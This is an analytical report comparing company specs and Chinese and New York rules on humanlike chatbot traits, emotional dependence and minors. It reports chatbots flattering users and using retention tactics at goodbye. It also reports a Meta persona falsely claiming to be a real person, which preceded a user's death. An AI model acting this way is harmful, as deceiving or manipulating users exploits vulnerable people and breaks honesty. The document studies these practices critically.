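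OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI itself decides which time benefits users, and it may also profit from that time. When it chose the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it treated a rise in users returning daily as a good sign.

OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI dropped most of the detailed rules on style. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that OpenAI removed the sections on loving humanity and being curious, which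 he does not regard as matters of style.

With the deletions, style should now depend more on each user's preferences, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. This matters for humanlike traits because someone who wants a chatbot to sound like a devoted friend will meet fewer written rules about tone.

The new Spec has more rules about memory, which makes a chatbot seem like someone who knows the user. The model should separate what the user told it from what it inferred, and it must not claim to have saved or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. It also should not bring up something from an earlier chat merely because it can. Cornelißen gives the example of a woman who tells ChatGPT she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. This rule is mainly about privacy, but it could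 also keep a chatbot from mentioning a user's divorce to create a sense of closeness.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people, so that they can tell a fault from an intended behaviour. Anthropic writes *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mainly for Claude and uses it in training. It relies less on rules and more on describing a character.

Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend who cares about them, because it makes their lives better and not because they feel compelled to. Claude should not flatter users or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Some reliance is fine if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a user who wants working code may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having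 other sources of support.

This is a better test than counting minutes, but Claude often has to apply it with little information. It may have access to one midnight conversation but not to the forty others from that month. People who are becoming dependent may also sincerely approve of their reliance, as some of GPT-4o's defenders did.

The rule on disclosure is much firmer. Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI persona. The word "sincerely" leaves room for role-play. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes this rule.

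Anthropic differs from OpenAI on feelings. It acknowledges that Claude might have some kind of consciousness or moral status, and says it cares about Claude's "psychological security, sense of self, and well-being" (Fortune, 2026). If Claude has something like emotions, Anthropic wants it to be able to express them in suitable settings and not habitually hide them. It also expects Claude to show the restraint of a good professional, who doesn't share every mood with a client. The constitution still requires honesty, so Claude shouldn't invent a feeling to please someone.

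A chatbot's sincere uncertainty about whether it has feelings can still have a commercial effect. A chatbot that might have feelings is more interesting than one that plainly has none, and it may be harder to leave. In the chat logs discussed earlier, conversations ran longer after a chatbot misrepresented its sentience. A lonely user might respond in much the same way to an honest "I don't know whether I feel anything."

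### Suleyman's case against AI that seems conscious

In August 2025 Suleyman published an essay warning about "seemingly conscious AI", meaning a system that shows the outward signs of consciousness so convincingly that people believe it is conscious, whether or not it is. Its features include fluent speech, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims of subjective experience and goals of its own. He thought developers could combine these within two or three years using existing techniques, but that such a system would appear only if someone built it that way. His main fear was that many people would then campaign for AI rights. He argued that companies should build AI to serve people rather than to be a person.

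That is close to Jang's concern with perceived consciousness, but Suleyman wants a stricter rule, under which an AI presents itself only as an AI and avoids claiming emotions such as shame or jealousy. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) states that AIs are not conscious and criticises Anthropic for training Claude to treat the question as open.

One of his objections is that Anthropic's reasoning is circular. The company trains Claude on a constitution that raises doubts about Claude's moral status, Claude repeats those doubts, and people then take the repetition as a sign of an inner self. This seems unfair as a description of Anthropic's own reasoning, because Anthropic concedes in the constitution that training contaminates Claude's statements about consciousness and says it doesn't count them as evidence. The objection works better for users, since hardly any of them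 have read the constitution and a thoughtful paragraph from Claude about its own nature may well impress them.

Suleyman also objects that Anthropic encourages Claude to "embrace certain human-like qualities". He argues that Claude will then imitate a friend or colleague so well that it seems to have a self and desires. He points out that when Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, it interviewed the model and gave it a blog for its "musings and reflections". Having a blog does make a model seem more human, but few users will form a bond with a chatbot because an older model has one.

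Microsoft's products follow Suleyman's rule only loosely. A month before the 2025 essay, he told interviewers that Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, would have a lasting identity, a room it lived in and signs of age. That October the company added Mico, an optional animated blob whose face reacts as people talk to Copilot. Mico doesn't claim to be human or conscious, so it doesn't technically break the rule. But a face that looks concerned when the user is sad invites the response Suleyman wants to discourage. He has been clearer about erotica, saying that same month that Microsoft would not offer it.

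He also knows the appeal of such products from experience. Before joining Microsoft, he co-founded Inflection AI, whose chatbot Pi was designed to be kind and supportive. Microsoft had released the chatbot XiaoIce years earlier.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct is mostly about keeping powerful AI under human control. It is 37 pages long and should guide models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Its best-known rules bar models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, notes that it covers models Microsoft develops itself. Copilot has long relied on OpenAI's models, so the code may not cover every model that Copilot's users talk to.

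### "Do you miss me when I'm gone?"

The table shows how each company's general approach would apply to four invented replies to this question. The imagined user is an adult who chats every evening and hasn't asked for role-play.

| Possible reply | OpenAI | Anthropic | Suleyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every minute. I hate it when you leave." | No | No | No |
| "No. I'm software and I have no feelings." | Allowed, though colder than intended | Claims more certainty than Anthropic thinks justified | Yes |
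| "I don't sit here waiting, but it's nice to hear from you. How was your day?" | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since "nice" hints at a feeling |
| "I'm not running between our chats, so I don't wait. Whether I feel anything at all is an open question." | Yes, especially if the user wants to discuss consciousness | Yes | No |

All three positions exclude the first reply, the kind the Harvard audit found in companion apps. They disagree mainly about the last reply, because Suleyman thinks that even raising the possibility of feelings misleads people, while Anthropic thinks it would be misleading to rule that possibility out.

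The third reply is probably the best answer for most people because it is friendly and tells the truth about the waiting. But it ends with a question that invites the user to stay, and none of the three positions offers a clear way to tell when such a question is polite and when it is a tactic to prolong the conversation. Mowshowitz complains that many new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so readers learn little from them about hard cases. This reply would be a useful hard case to add.

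### What a business customer can change

The answers can differ when another company builds an app on one of these models. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out five levels:

- Root rules come from the Spec, and nobody can override them.
- System rules come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age.
- Developer instructions come from the business that builds the app.
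- User instructions come from the person chatting.
- Guidelines are the weakest defaults, and context alone can displace them. A request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

Mowshowitz found this hierarchy essentially unchanged in the 2026 edition.

OpenAI treats warmth and tone as guidelines, and truthfulness as a stronger default that only an explicit instruction can override. A developer could therefore create "Mia", a girlfriend with an invented childhood in Lisbon, and tell the model to stay in character. OpenAI's root rules and separate usage policies would still apply. OpenAI also promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Whether that covers a Mia who sulks when users say goodbye depends on what OpenAI counts as manipulation.

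OpenAI promises that personalisation in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, will never override any principle above the guideline level. It encourages developers to do the same but doesn't require it.

OpenAI gives developers so much freedom partly because it expects apps with overly restrictive rules to lose customers to competitors. Competition may correct an app that refuses too much, but it won't correct one that people find too hard to leave, because the features that make that app worse for its users also gain it customers.

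Anthropic lets business customers give Claude another name and personality, but they can't have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or manipulate users against their own interests. "Mia" could exist on Claude, but she would have to drop the story about Lisbon if a user sincerely asked whether she was an AI. This is the clearest practical difference between the two companies' rules, and it gives people who use apps built on Claude a protection that California's SB 243 doesn't.

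Meta's rules for its chatbots were permissive, and xAI went further with its chatbot Ani. In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed that passage. The rules also didn't prohibit a chatbot from telling users it was a real person or proposing to meet them. One of Meta's personas, "Big sis Billie", repeatedly assured a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man that she was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way there and died.

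Meta's case also shows why publication is useful. Meta kept the passage about children internally until a reporter read it, then withdrew it almost as soon as the public could see it.

### Whether the models follow the rules

OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and gives several reasons. Training may lag behind a new edition, it can teach bad habits by accident, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

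*SpecEval* (2025) tested whether 16 models from six developers followed their companies' published rules. It used prompts written to test more than 100 statements from those rules, and models from the same developers judged whether the replies complied. Compliance fell short by up to 20%, even though a developer's model might be expected to judge that developer's other models leniently. The models are now old, and the test covered many kinds of behaviour, not just humanlike traits.

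OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test of emotional reliance, using difficult conversations in which a user shows signs of unhealthy attachment. GPT-5's August 2025 version gave acceptable replies about half the time, and its October version about 97% of the time. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October update.

Such a large improvement in two months suggests that companies can change this behaviour quickly when they decide to measure it. But an automated grader judged the replies against OpenAI's own idea of a good answer, and even a good answer may not make the user less dependent. MIT's tests of GPT-5, described earlier, had less encouraging results for users who felt addicted to chatbots.

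In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests covering as much of the Spec as possible with a small number of scenarios. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, though a little of this comes from judging older models by newer rules. Because the tests are public, outsiders can examine its choice of scenarios.

### What holds the companies to their word

Very little legally binds a company to its own guidance. Lawfare, a legal publication, has argued that Claude's constitution is not law, despite its name. Anthropic wrote it, interprets it and can rewrite it, and users can't appeal to a court. The same is true of OpenAI's Model Spec. Consumer protection agencies can pursue a company for deceptive promises, but a promise is hard to enforce when the company admits that its models don't yet fully live up to it.

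California's Adam's Law will bind the companies more tightly where children are concerned, because it restricts chatbots' claims to be conscious or capable of emotion. Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, but the law may still apply to it. If so, Claude could presumably say that whether it is conscious is an open question, since that isn't a claim to be conscious, though a court might have to decide.

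Commercial interest may predict which promises will last better than law does. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and developers, who pay for work and gain nothing when an employee lingers to chat. In February 2026 it promised to keep Claude free of advertising, arguing that ads would create an incentive to prolong conversations even when a short one might be more useful. Its 2025 study of Claude found that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. Anthropic therefore gives up little by discouraging dependence, which makes the promise more believable, though less impressive.

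When OpenAI announced advertising in January 2026, it said that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that ads would not influence answers. Both statements can be true while the company still tries to raise the number of people who open the app every day, as its October 2025 memo had proposed. Advertisers pay to reach those people however long they stay. OpenAI's commitment on time spent does not cover the number of daily users, which seems to be the measure it cares about most.

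Microsoft's AI chief warns against chatbots that seem conscious, but the company gave its own chatbot, Copilot, a face. Advertising and competition may explain why. Microsoft has shown ads in Copilot and its predecessor, Bing Chat, since 2023, and it has to compete with ChatGPT for consumers. However, it earns most of its money from software and cloud computing, so it could easily afford to make Copilot plainer.

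### "Please trust your users"

Some users think these companies should not set such limits. One reader, signing as Starling, replied to Jang's essay that people in relationships with chatbots are "adults with agency" who know what they are talking to. Starling asked why companies should intervene at all if the models are only code, and argued that age checks could protect children without making everyone else's conversations blander. Another reader told OpenAI that it had no right to interfere with relationships, "real or imagined".

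The argument about code doesn't work, because a product with no inner life can still affect people through its design, as a slot machine does. OpenAI also can't leave ChatGPT's manner untouched, because training shapes every version of it, including the ones that users loved. The appeal to adult choice is much stronger. The evidence supports Starling's point that most such users aren't confused about what a chatbot is, and an adult who asks for a romantic character has made a deliberate choice. Limits on the default personality are easier to justify than limits on a requested persona, because the default also reaches people who came for something else, such as help with a spreadsheet.

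OpenAI has moved some way towards its critics. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, the new Spec warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". GPT should raise considerations the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to them. If someone has talked to it every night for a month, it might mention the friends they used to see, but carry on talking if they would rather not discuss it. This respects the user's choice, but it also lets the person most attached to the chatbot dismiss the only safeguard with one sentence, and OpenAI benefits by keeping a daily user.

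## China's rules for chatbots that simulate emotional relationships

California's legislature dropped its proposed limit on encouraging adults to use companion chatbots more, but China has adopted a broader limit that protects users of every age. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026 with four other agencies that oversee economic planning, industry, policing and markets. The Measures took effect on 15 July.

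### Which chatbots count

*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, contains all 32 articles of the rules. Article 2 covers services offered to the public in China that use AI to simulate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and that provide continuing emotional interaction. It exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research unless they involve such interaction.

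The definition depends on how a chatbot behaves, not how a company markets it, so a general-purpose assistant could fall under the rules. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute for AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, gives the example of a work tool that quietly acquires "emotional memory" and gradually becomes a companion. Zhang told the Southern Metropolis Daily, in Feng (2026), *拟人化互动服务之变*, that the decisive word is "continuing", but the Measures don't specify how much conversation makes an interaction continuing. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also find the definitions inadequate, and object that the Measures leave it unclear which companies have the duties. They propose different duties for direct and indirect providers.

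### Dependence, notices and the right to leave

Article 8 prohibits companies from pandering to users excessively and inducing emotional dependence or addiction, to the detriment of their real relationships. It also prohibits emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. The first ban, read literally, may require proof that a user's real relationships suffered. Article 10 requires no such proof. It bars companies from making it a "service goal" to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence, but a regulator would have to show what the company's goal was.

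Under Article 18, companies must tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Unlike the European and Californian rules, the article has no exception for obvious cases, so the requirement covers even an app called "AI Girlfriend". If a company notices that someone is becoming too dependent, it must show a pop-up or similar notice that the replies come from an AI. Companies must also remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties this reminder to dependent users. There is little evidence on whether such reminders work.

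Article 19 covers the goodbye tactics that the Harvard researchers found. When a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction. A chatbot that replies "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" appears to breach this rule, at least if typing "goodbye" counts as asking to leave.

### Crises, children and older people

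If a user shows extreme emotion, Article 13 requires the chatbot to respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help. If someone is clearly at risk of suicide or faces a major financial loss, the company must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Users must provide these contacts when they register. This could save lives, but users may confide less if they know the company could call someone close to them. The monitoring could also be used to detect political speech, since Article 8 bans politically subversive content as well as encouragement of suicide.

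Article 14 bars companies from offering virtual partners, virtual relatives or similar intimate relationships to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other humanlike services. Companies must take effective measures to identify minors and move them to a special mode with reminders and time limits. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block characters and limit spending. In China, it would be illegal to offer a 14-year-old a character like the one Sewell Setzer talked to if it acted as a romantic partner. The Measures don't specify whether a virtual best friend counts as an intimate relationship.

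For older people, Article 15 requires only guidance on healthy use, prominent warnings and prompt answers to requests for help. Dong and Wang argue that age alone is too crude a measure of vulnerability and that the law should also consider a user's mental condition. That seems right, since a grieving 40-year-old may need more protection than a contented 70-year-old. But considering mental condition would require companies to collect or infer very private information.

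### Assessments and penalties

Companies must carry out a safety assessment and report it to the provincial internet regulator when they launch a humanlike service or add related features, and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service, among other things. App stores must check that companies have done the assessment and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

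Where other laws set no penalty, regulators can warn a company and order it to correct violations and suspend new registrations. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If a violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (at most about $30,000). California can seek about the same amount for intentional violations of Adam's Law involving two children. Losing its app would hurt a large company far more than the fine.

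### What changed after the draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) had published a draft on 27 December and taken comments until 25 January.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with named exemptions |
| Pop-up that the replies come from an AI | At first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence | On signs of dependence |
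| After two hours | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Users' dependence | Company must assess it and intervene in cases of addiction | Company must be able to warn of it, and must act on signs it discovers |
| Suicide risk | A human takes over the conversation | Company intervenes and alerts a contact |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives; consent under 14 for other services |
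| Older people | No simulation of their relatives | Guidance and warnings |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent needed | Separate consent needed only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines in the rules themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The final text is stricter about children and penalties and looser about most other things. Some of the changes match what critics had asked for. In the law firm commentary *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, Jia and Long (2026) suggested that "emotional interaction" needed a clearer definition. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, warned that the draft could impose significant burdens on companies. Having staff take over conversations would have been among the most expensive duties, because an app with millions of users would need people on call all night. But the timing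 doesn't prove that the critics caused the changes.

The change to the rule on training data received little attention, though it most directly affects the commercial incentive. Under the draft, a Chinese company would have needed each user's separate consent to do what Chai did and train a reward model on conversation logs. Now it needs that consent only where the conversations contain sensitive personal information. It may use other conversations to learn what keeps people talking, as long as inducing dependence isn't the goal. Conversations with a companion chatbot often contain sensitive information, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how carefully companies sort them.

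The draft's ban on imitating an older user's relatives would have prevented a widower from talking to a simulation of his late wife, and a company from using his absent son's voice to sell him things. The final text permits the simulated wife and presumably still prohibits the sales tactic as manipulation, which is a better rule if regulators can distinguish between the two uses.

### What companies did

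The companies behind the largest general-purpose assistants removed more than the Measures required. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot and the most popular in China, let users create an "agent" with its own name, character and voice. ByteDance closed the feature on 15 July and gave users until 15 October to save their data. Alibaba disabled Qwen's humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July and its other agents five days later, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its assistant, Yuanbao.

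The Measures don't ban companions for adults. Zhang thinks the companies shut down all user-made agents because they couldn't check each one for forbidden emotional features. Compliance may not have been the only reason. Doubao cited only "product adjustment", and Liu Dingding, an industry observer, suggested in Ma and Zhang (2026), *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, that the companies also wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports that ByteDance's notice pointed users to a separate companion app. A separate app is easier to supervise, but it gives people who had only wanted help with homework or letters a reason to install a product designed to encourage emotional attachment.

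Companion apps mostly added identity checks. The People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) found that EVE, MoMood and others required adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Some blocked minors from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Identity checks are harder to evade than a request for a date of birth, which Replika uses, but they link users' legal identities to what may be their most private conversations.

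On 30 June, UBTech announced humanlike companion robots that cost at least 119,800 yuan. It says the robots are for adults and offer company, not an intimate relationship. That distinction will be hard to maintain once customers take the robots home.

### Enforcement so far

Regulators had begun to act before July. In April and May, reporters from the Southern Metropolis Daily tested several companion apps and found teenage modes that users could skip with one tap, sexualised characters, and intimate scenes for sale. After the report, the internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district pressed the operator of one app, EchoMe, to withdraw it from app stores and fix its faults. The app had not returned by 21 July. Another, Miaowu Xiaoshouji, added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters after the Measures took effect, including one described as a 16-year-old girl.

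On 20 July the Cyberspace Administration announced a national campaign whose targets include personas that produce suggestive or vulgar content. A commentator quoted by Feng says that regulators in Shanghai have removed 14,000 agents. Coverage of these first weeks includes no mention of fines, and the known cases concern sex and children. Reporters can document an indecent character in a minute, but dependence on a chatbot is harder to document because it takes months to develop and leaves less visible evidence.

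### How users reacted

Many Doubao and Qwen users were upset, and some wrote that they were heartbroken. Others on Weibo, a social media platform, thought the closures were sensible. *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (Sixth Tone, 2026) reported in September that some people felt an "emotional void". Users of Replika and GPT-4o had described much the same feeling. The Measures require companies to announce a closure in advance where they can, but don't require them to close the service gradually or give refunds.

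Some customers had paid for what they lost. Cheng (2026), in *告别“赛博恋人”？*, found 344 complaints on a consumer site about agents, though not all concerned the new rules. In one, a self-described minor who had bought a custom companion said the app now kept forcing changes to it and restricted its flirtatious side. The Measures are supposed to have that effect on a minor's companion, but the company had sold it to the child and, according to the complaint, gave no warning and offered no way to reach customer service.

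### Dependence or choice

Zhang considers the lack of a threshold the hardest problem in applying the rules. Nobody has defined in numbers when a chatbot is "inducing addiction" or when a user's distress calls for intervention, so companies risk acting too early or too late. Hours of use would not be an adequate threshold, because a student who keeps trying to go to bed may spend as many hours chatting as someone who enjoys the companionship.

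*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with American laws. According to Xin, American law lets users decide how deep the relationship becomes and intervenes mainly in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and expects companies to build protection into the design. The contrast is weaker for adults than it sounds, because neither version of the Measures caps how long they may talk to a chatbot.

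Article 18 expects companies to notice which individuals have become dependent. Suppose that 5% of an app's million users are dependent, and that its software correctly flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

correct flags: 50,000 × 0.90 = 45,000

false flags: 950,000 × 0.05 = 47,500

More than half of the people flagged would not be dependent. That matters little if they only see a pop-up, but a flag would be a poor basis for restricting their accounts. Companies also have a reason to avoid looking for problems, since they only have to show the pop-up once they discover one. The draft would have required them to assess dependence, which would have made problems harder to ignore but increased surveillance.

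Several Chinese scholars would examine the product rather than the user. Legal Daily's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026) argues that individually lawful messages can add up to emotional manipulation, so regulators have to trace them to the service's design and goals. Yao Rong, a professor of education at East China Normal University, told the People's Daily that pop-ups don't prove a company has done its duty if the design still keeps users talking longer. Zhang Li, a law professor quoted in Legal Daily's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), wants special assessments and limits for features that may induce dependence or heavy spending.

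Companies can already measure a design's effect on use. If an app turned off its "before you go" replies for a random half of its users, and their average daily use fell from 60 minutes to 50, those replies would account for ten of the 60 minutes. The test can't show which users were affected or that the ten minutes were harmful, since a clearer voice might add as many. But a clearer voice would mostly add time before people try to leave, while the replies add time afterwards. The Measures don't require companies to run such tests or hand over the results.

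Evidence about goals may be easier to find at first, because a Chinese regulator could ask a company to explain statements like MiniMax's about deepening emotional bonds or Chai's about screen time. But companies would soon learn to avoid writing such statements.

The right to leave is the easiest rule to enforce because inspectors don't have to judge anyone's motives or state of mind. An inspector could send an app 200 goodbyes, as the Harvard researchers did, and count how often it tries to keep the user talking. This test would miss users who never want to leave, whose cases are the hardest to judge from outside.

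## New York's ban on humanlike chatbot features for minors

China bans virtual partners for minors, and New York has gone further by banning the behaviour that makes a chatbot seem like a friend. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, after both houses of the legislature passed it unanimously in June. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to anyone under 18, or to anyone whose age they haven't checked.

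Under the bill's text, the ban starts on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave the date as 1 June, and a memo accompanying the governor's approval that might change the date. Other coverage agrees with the bill's text.

### Claims to be human, and claims to be a friend

The law bans output suggesting that a chatbot is human, is alive, or has human emotions, even when the chatbot is playing a fictional character. It separately bans deceiving minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". The test for deception includes the likely effect on "credulous and unthinking minors", so a company can't defend itself by arguing that most teenagers would not be deceived.

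Judging by the chat logs discussed earlier, chatbots' claims to have feelings seem to help engagement. But the ban also rules out a good deal of harmless role-play. A pupil couldn't interview a chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln for a history project or order dinner from one playing a French waiter. Read literally, the law covers any living character, including a talking dragon.

The phrase "non-sentient nature" also implies that chatbots are known not to be sentient, but Anthropic wants Claude to treat that question as open. As with Adam's Law, a court might have to decide whether Claude could still express that uncertainty. In New York, this could apply even to conversations with adults whose ages Anthropic hasn't checked.

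Another provision bars chatbots from stating or implying that they have a personal or professional relationship with the user, or that they are an authority figure. Such a role gives people a reason to come back, and some of the long-term users Chen and Hiniker interviewed felt responsible for their companions. Without the role, a lonely teenager may lose a source of short-term comfort, but the ban has a clear benefit in stopping characters from posing as a child's therapist. A tutoring app can still teach without calling itself a tutor, though correcting a child's algebra every evening might imply that role.

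### Opinions, flattery and questions about feelings

A single clause bans both emotional appeals and personal opinions, whether or not the user asked for them, though the two have little in common. A companion chatbot makes an emotional appeal when it begs a child not to log off, and a child loses nothing useful without such appeals. Opinions make a chatbot seem like a person, which probably helps engagement a little, but children often have good reasons to ask for them. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York business group opposing the first draft, gives the example of a tutor that tells a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer."

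The law also bans chatbots from flattering minors. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed the commercial appeal of flattery. The law doesn't define the term. Deserved praise presumably doesn't count, but a cautious company might remove it too. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) warned that the bill would eliminate special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate pupils. That warning seems too strong, because a tool can still tell a child that an answer is right and explain why.

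The law also bans unprompted questions about the user's emotions, which usually invite more personal replies than questions about homework do. If a child mentions a bad day, the chatbot can presumably ask what happened. The rule is less clear when a child asks how many painkillers are dangerous but says nothing about feelings. A good adult would ask if the child was all right, but a chatbot that did so might be breaking the rule. New York's 2025 companion law, which remains in force, requires a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, but it covers fewer chatbots. The attorney general could clarify this with a sentence in the regulations.

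### Memory and engagement

Under the memory rule, a chatbot may not use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters that it learned more than twelve hours ago or in any previous session. The second condition is much stricter than the first, because a child who starts a new session ten minutes after closing the app has to explain that information again.

Memory makes a chatbot harder to replace, because a rival app would know nothing about the user. It also lets a companion chatbot ask about yesterday's argument with a friend. But without memory, a chatbot could suggest a recipe with almonds on Tuesday to a child who mentioned a nut allergy on Monday, and someone with dyslexia might have to ask for short paragraphs every day. The law makes no exception for children who want the chatbot to remember.

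According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about minors' health, but the law's text doesn't go that far. It restricts what a chatbot uses in conversation, and the only data it requires companies to delete routinely is what they collect to check ages. Unless another privacy law prohibits it, companies could apparently still store what a child tells a chatbot in confidence and train a reward model on it.

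The rule on engagement is the weakest of the twelve. It bans output that optimises engagement in a way that "supersedes" the chatbot's safety guardrails. The Business Council rightly called an almost identical rule in the first draft vague and circular. Each company writes its own guardrails, so the rule does little to restrict a company that writes few. A reward model like Chai's could keep choosing replies for children as long as the replies stayed within the company's guardrails.

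New York limits engagement mainly by removing the humanlike traits that companies use to increase it, so it also seems to allow a slightly altered form of the curiosity hook that worked best in the Harvard experiments. For example, "Before you go, there's a trick that makes this much easier" includes no claim of feelings or a relationship. California's Adam's Law, which covers discouraging children from taking breaks, looks better suited to stopping such messages.

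The attorney general can add other features to the ban by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors. The Business Council objects that this would make companies comply with rules that could keep changing. But the power is useful because companies can invent new features quickly, and they would be able to read any new regulation before having to comply with it.

The remaining three bans concern content. A chatbot may not promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse. It may not encourage secrecy, self-isolation or avoiding help from professionals and appropriate adults. It may not produce or describe sexually explicit conduct. CCIA argued that the rule on self-isolation could prohibit basic public health warnings, such as telling a child with flu to stay at home, but a court is unlikely to read it that way.

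### A 15-year-old asks about an essay

Suppose a 15-year-old pastes an essay on *Macbeth* into a general-purpose assistant and asks, "What do you think of it?" The replies below are invented. No court has yet interpreted the law.

| Possible reply | Probable status under S9051B |
|---|---|
| "I loved this! You're the best writer I've talked to all week." | Illegal, as a claimed emotion and flattery |
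| "I think your second paragraph is the weakest." | Illegal if read literally, as a personal opinion |
| "The second paragraph calls Macbeth ambitious but has no quotation. A line from Act 1 would help." | Legal |
| "The opening works well because it starts with the prophecy." | Legal, if the praise is deserved |
| "You were worried about your grades last week. Is this essay stressing you out?" | Illegal, for using an earlier session and asking about emotions |

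The third reply gives the student everything useful in the second and more, so the student loses little from the ban on opinions here. The ban may even help by pushing the chatbot to give reasons. However, "I think" also warns the reader that a judgment could be wrong. "The second paragraph is the weakest" sounds more like a fact, and a chatbot that phrases everything as fact may seem more authoritative to a teenager than one that admits to having opinions, even though the law also forbids chatbots to act as authority figures.

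### Nearly every chatbot, and every unchecked user

The law applies to any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all fit that description, so the law's name for the products it regulates, "covered AI companions", is misleading.

Supporters wanted the ban to be this broad. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, helped write the bill. Its fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, argues that general-purpose chatbots can cause the same harm as companion chatbots and have more young users. It also argues that children who start with homework and move on to personal topics are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. That fits the British finding that nearly everyone who sought emotional support from AI used a general-purpose chatbot.

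The exemptions are narrow. A company may offer the listed features in a customer-service chatbot, or in a tool for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. Systems that businesses use internally are also exempt. A tutor that can discuss only mathematics might qualify as research or technical assistance, though the law doesn't mention education. Language models are difficult to confine to one subject, so a shop's chatbot could lose its exemption if a minor got it to discuss an unrelated topic.

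A company may offer the listed features only if it has checked the user's age by a permitted method and does not actually know that the user is a minor. These conditions work together, although the Business Council saw a contradiction between them because a company that must check everyone's age can hardly rely on ignorance. The first condition stops a company from avoiding its duties by never asking users' ages, and the second protects it if a proper check wrongly classifies a 17-year-old as an adult.

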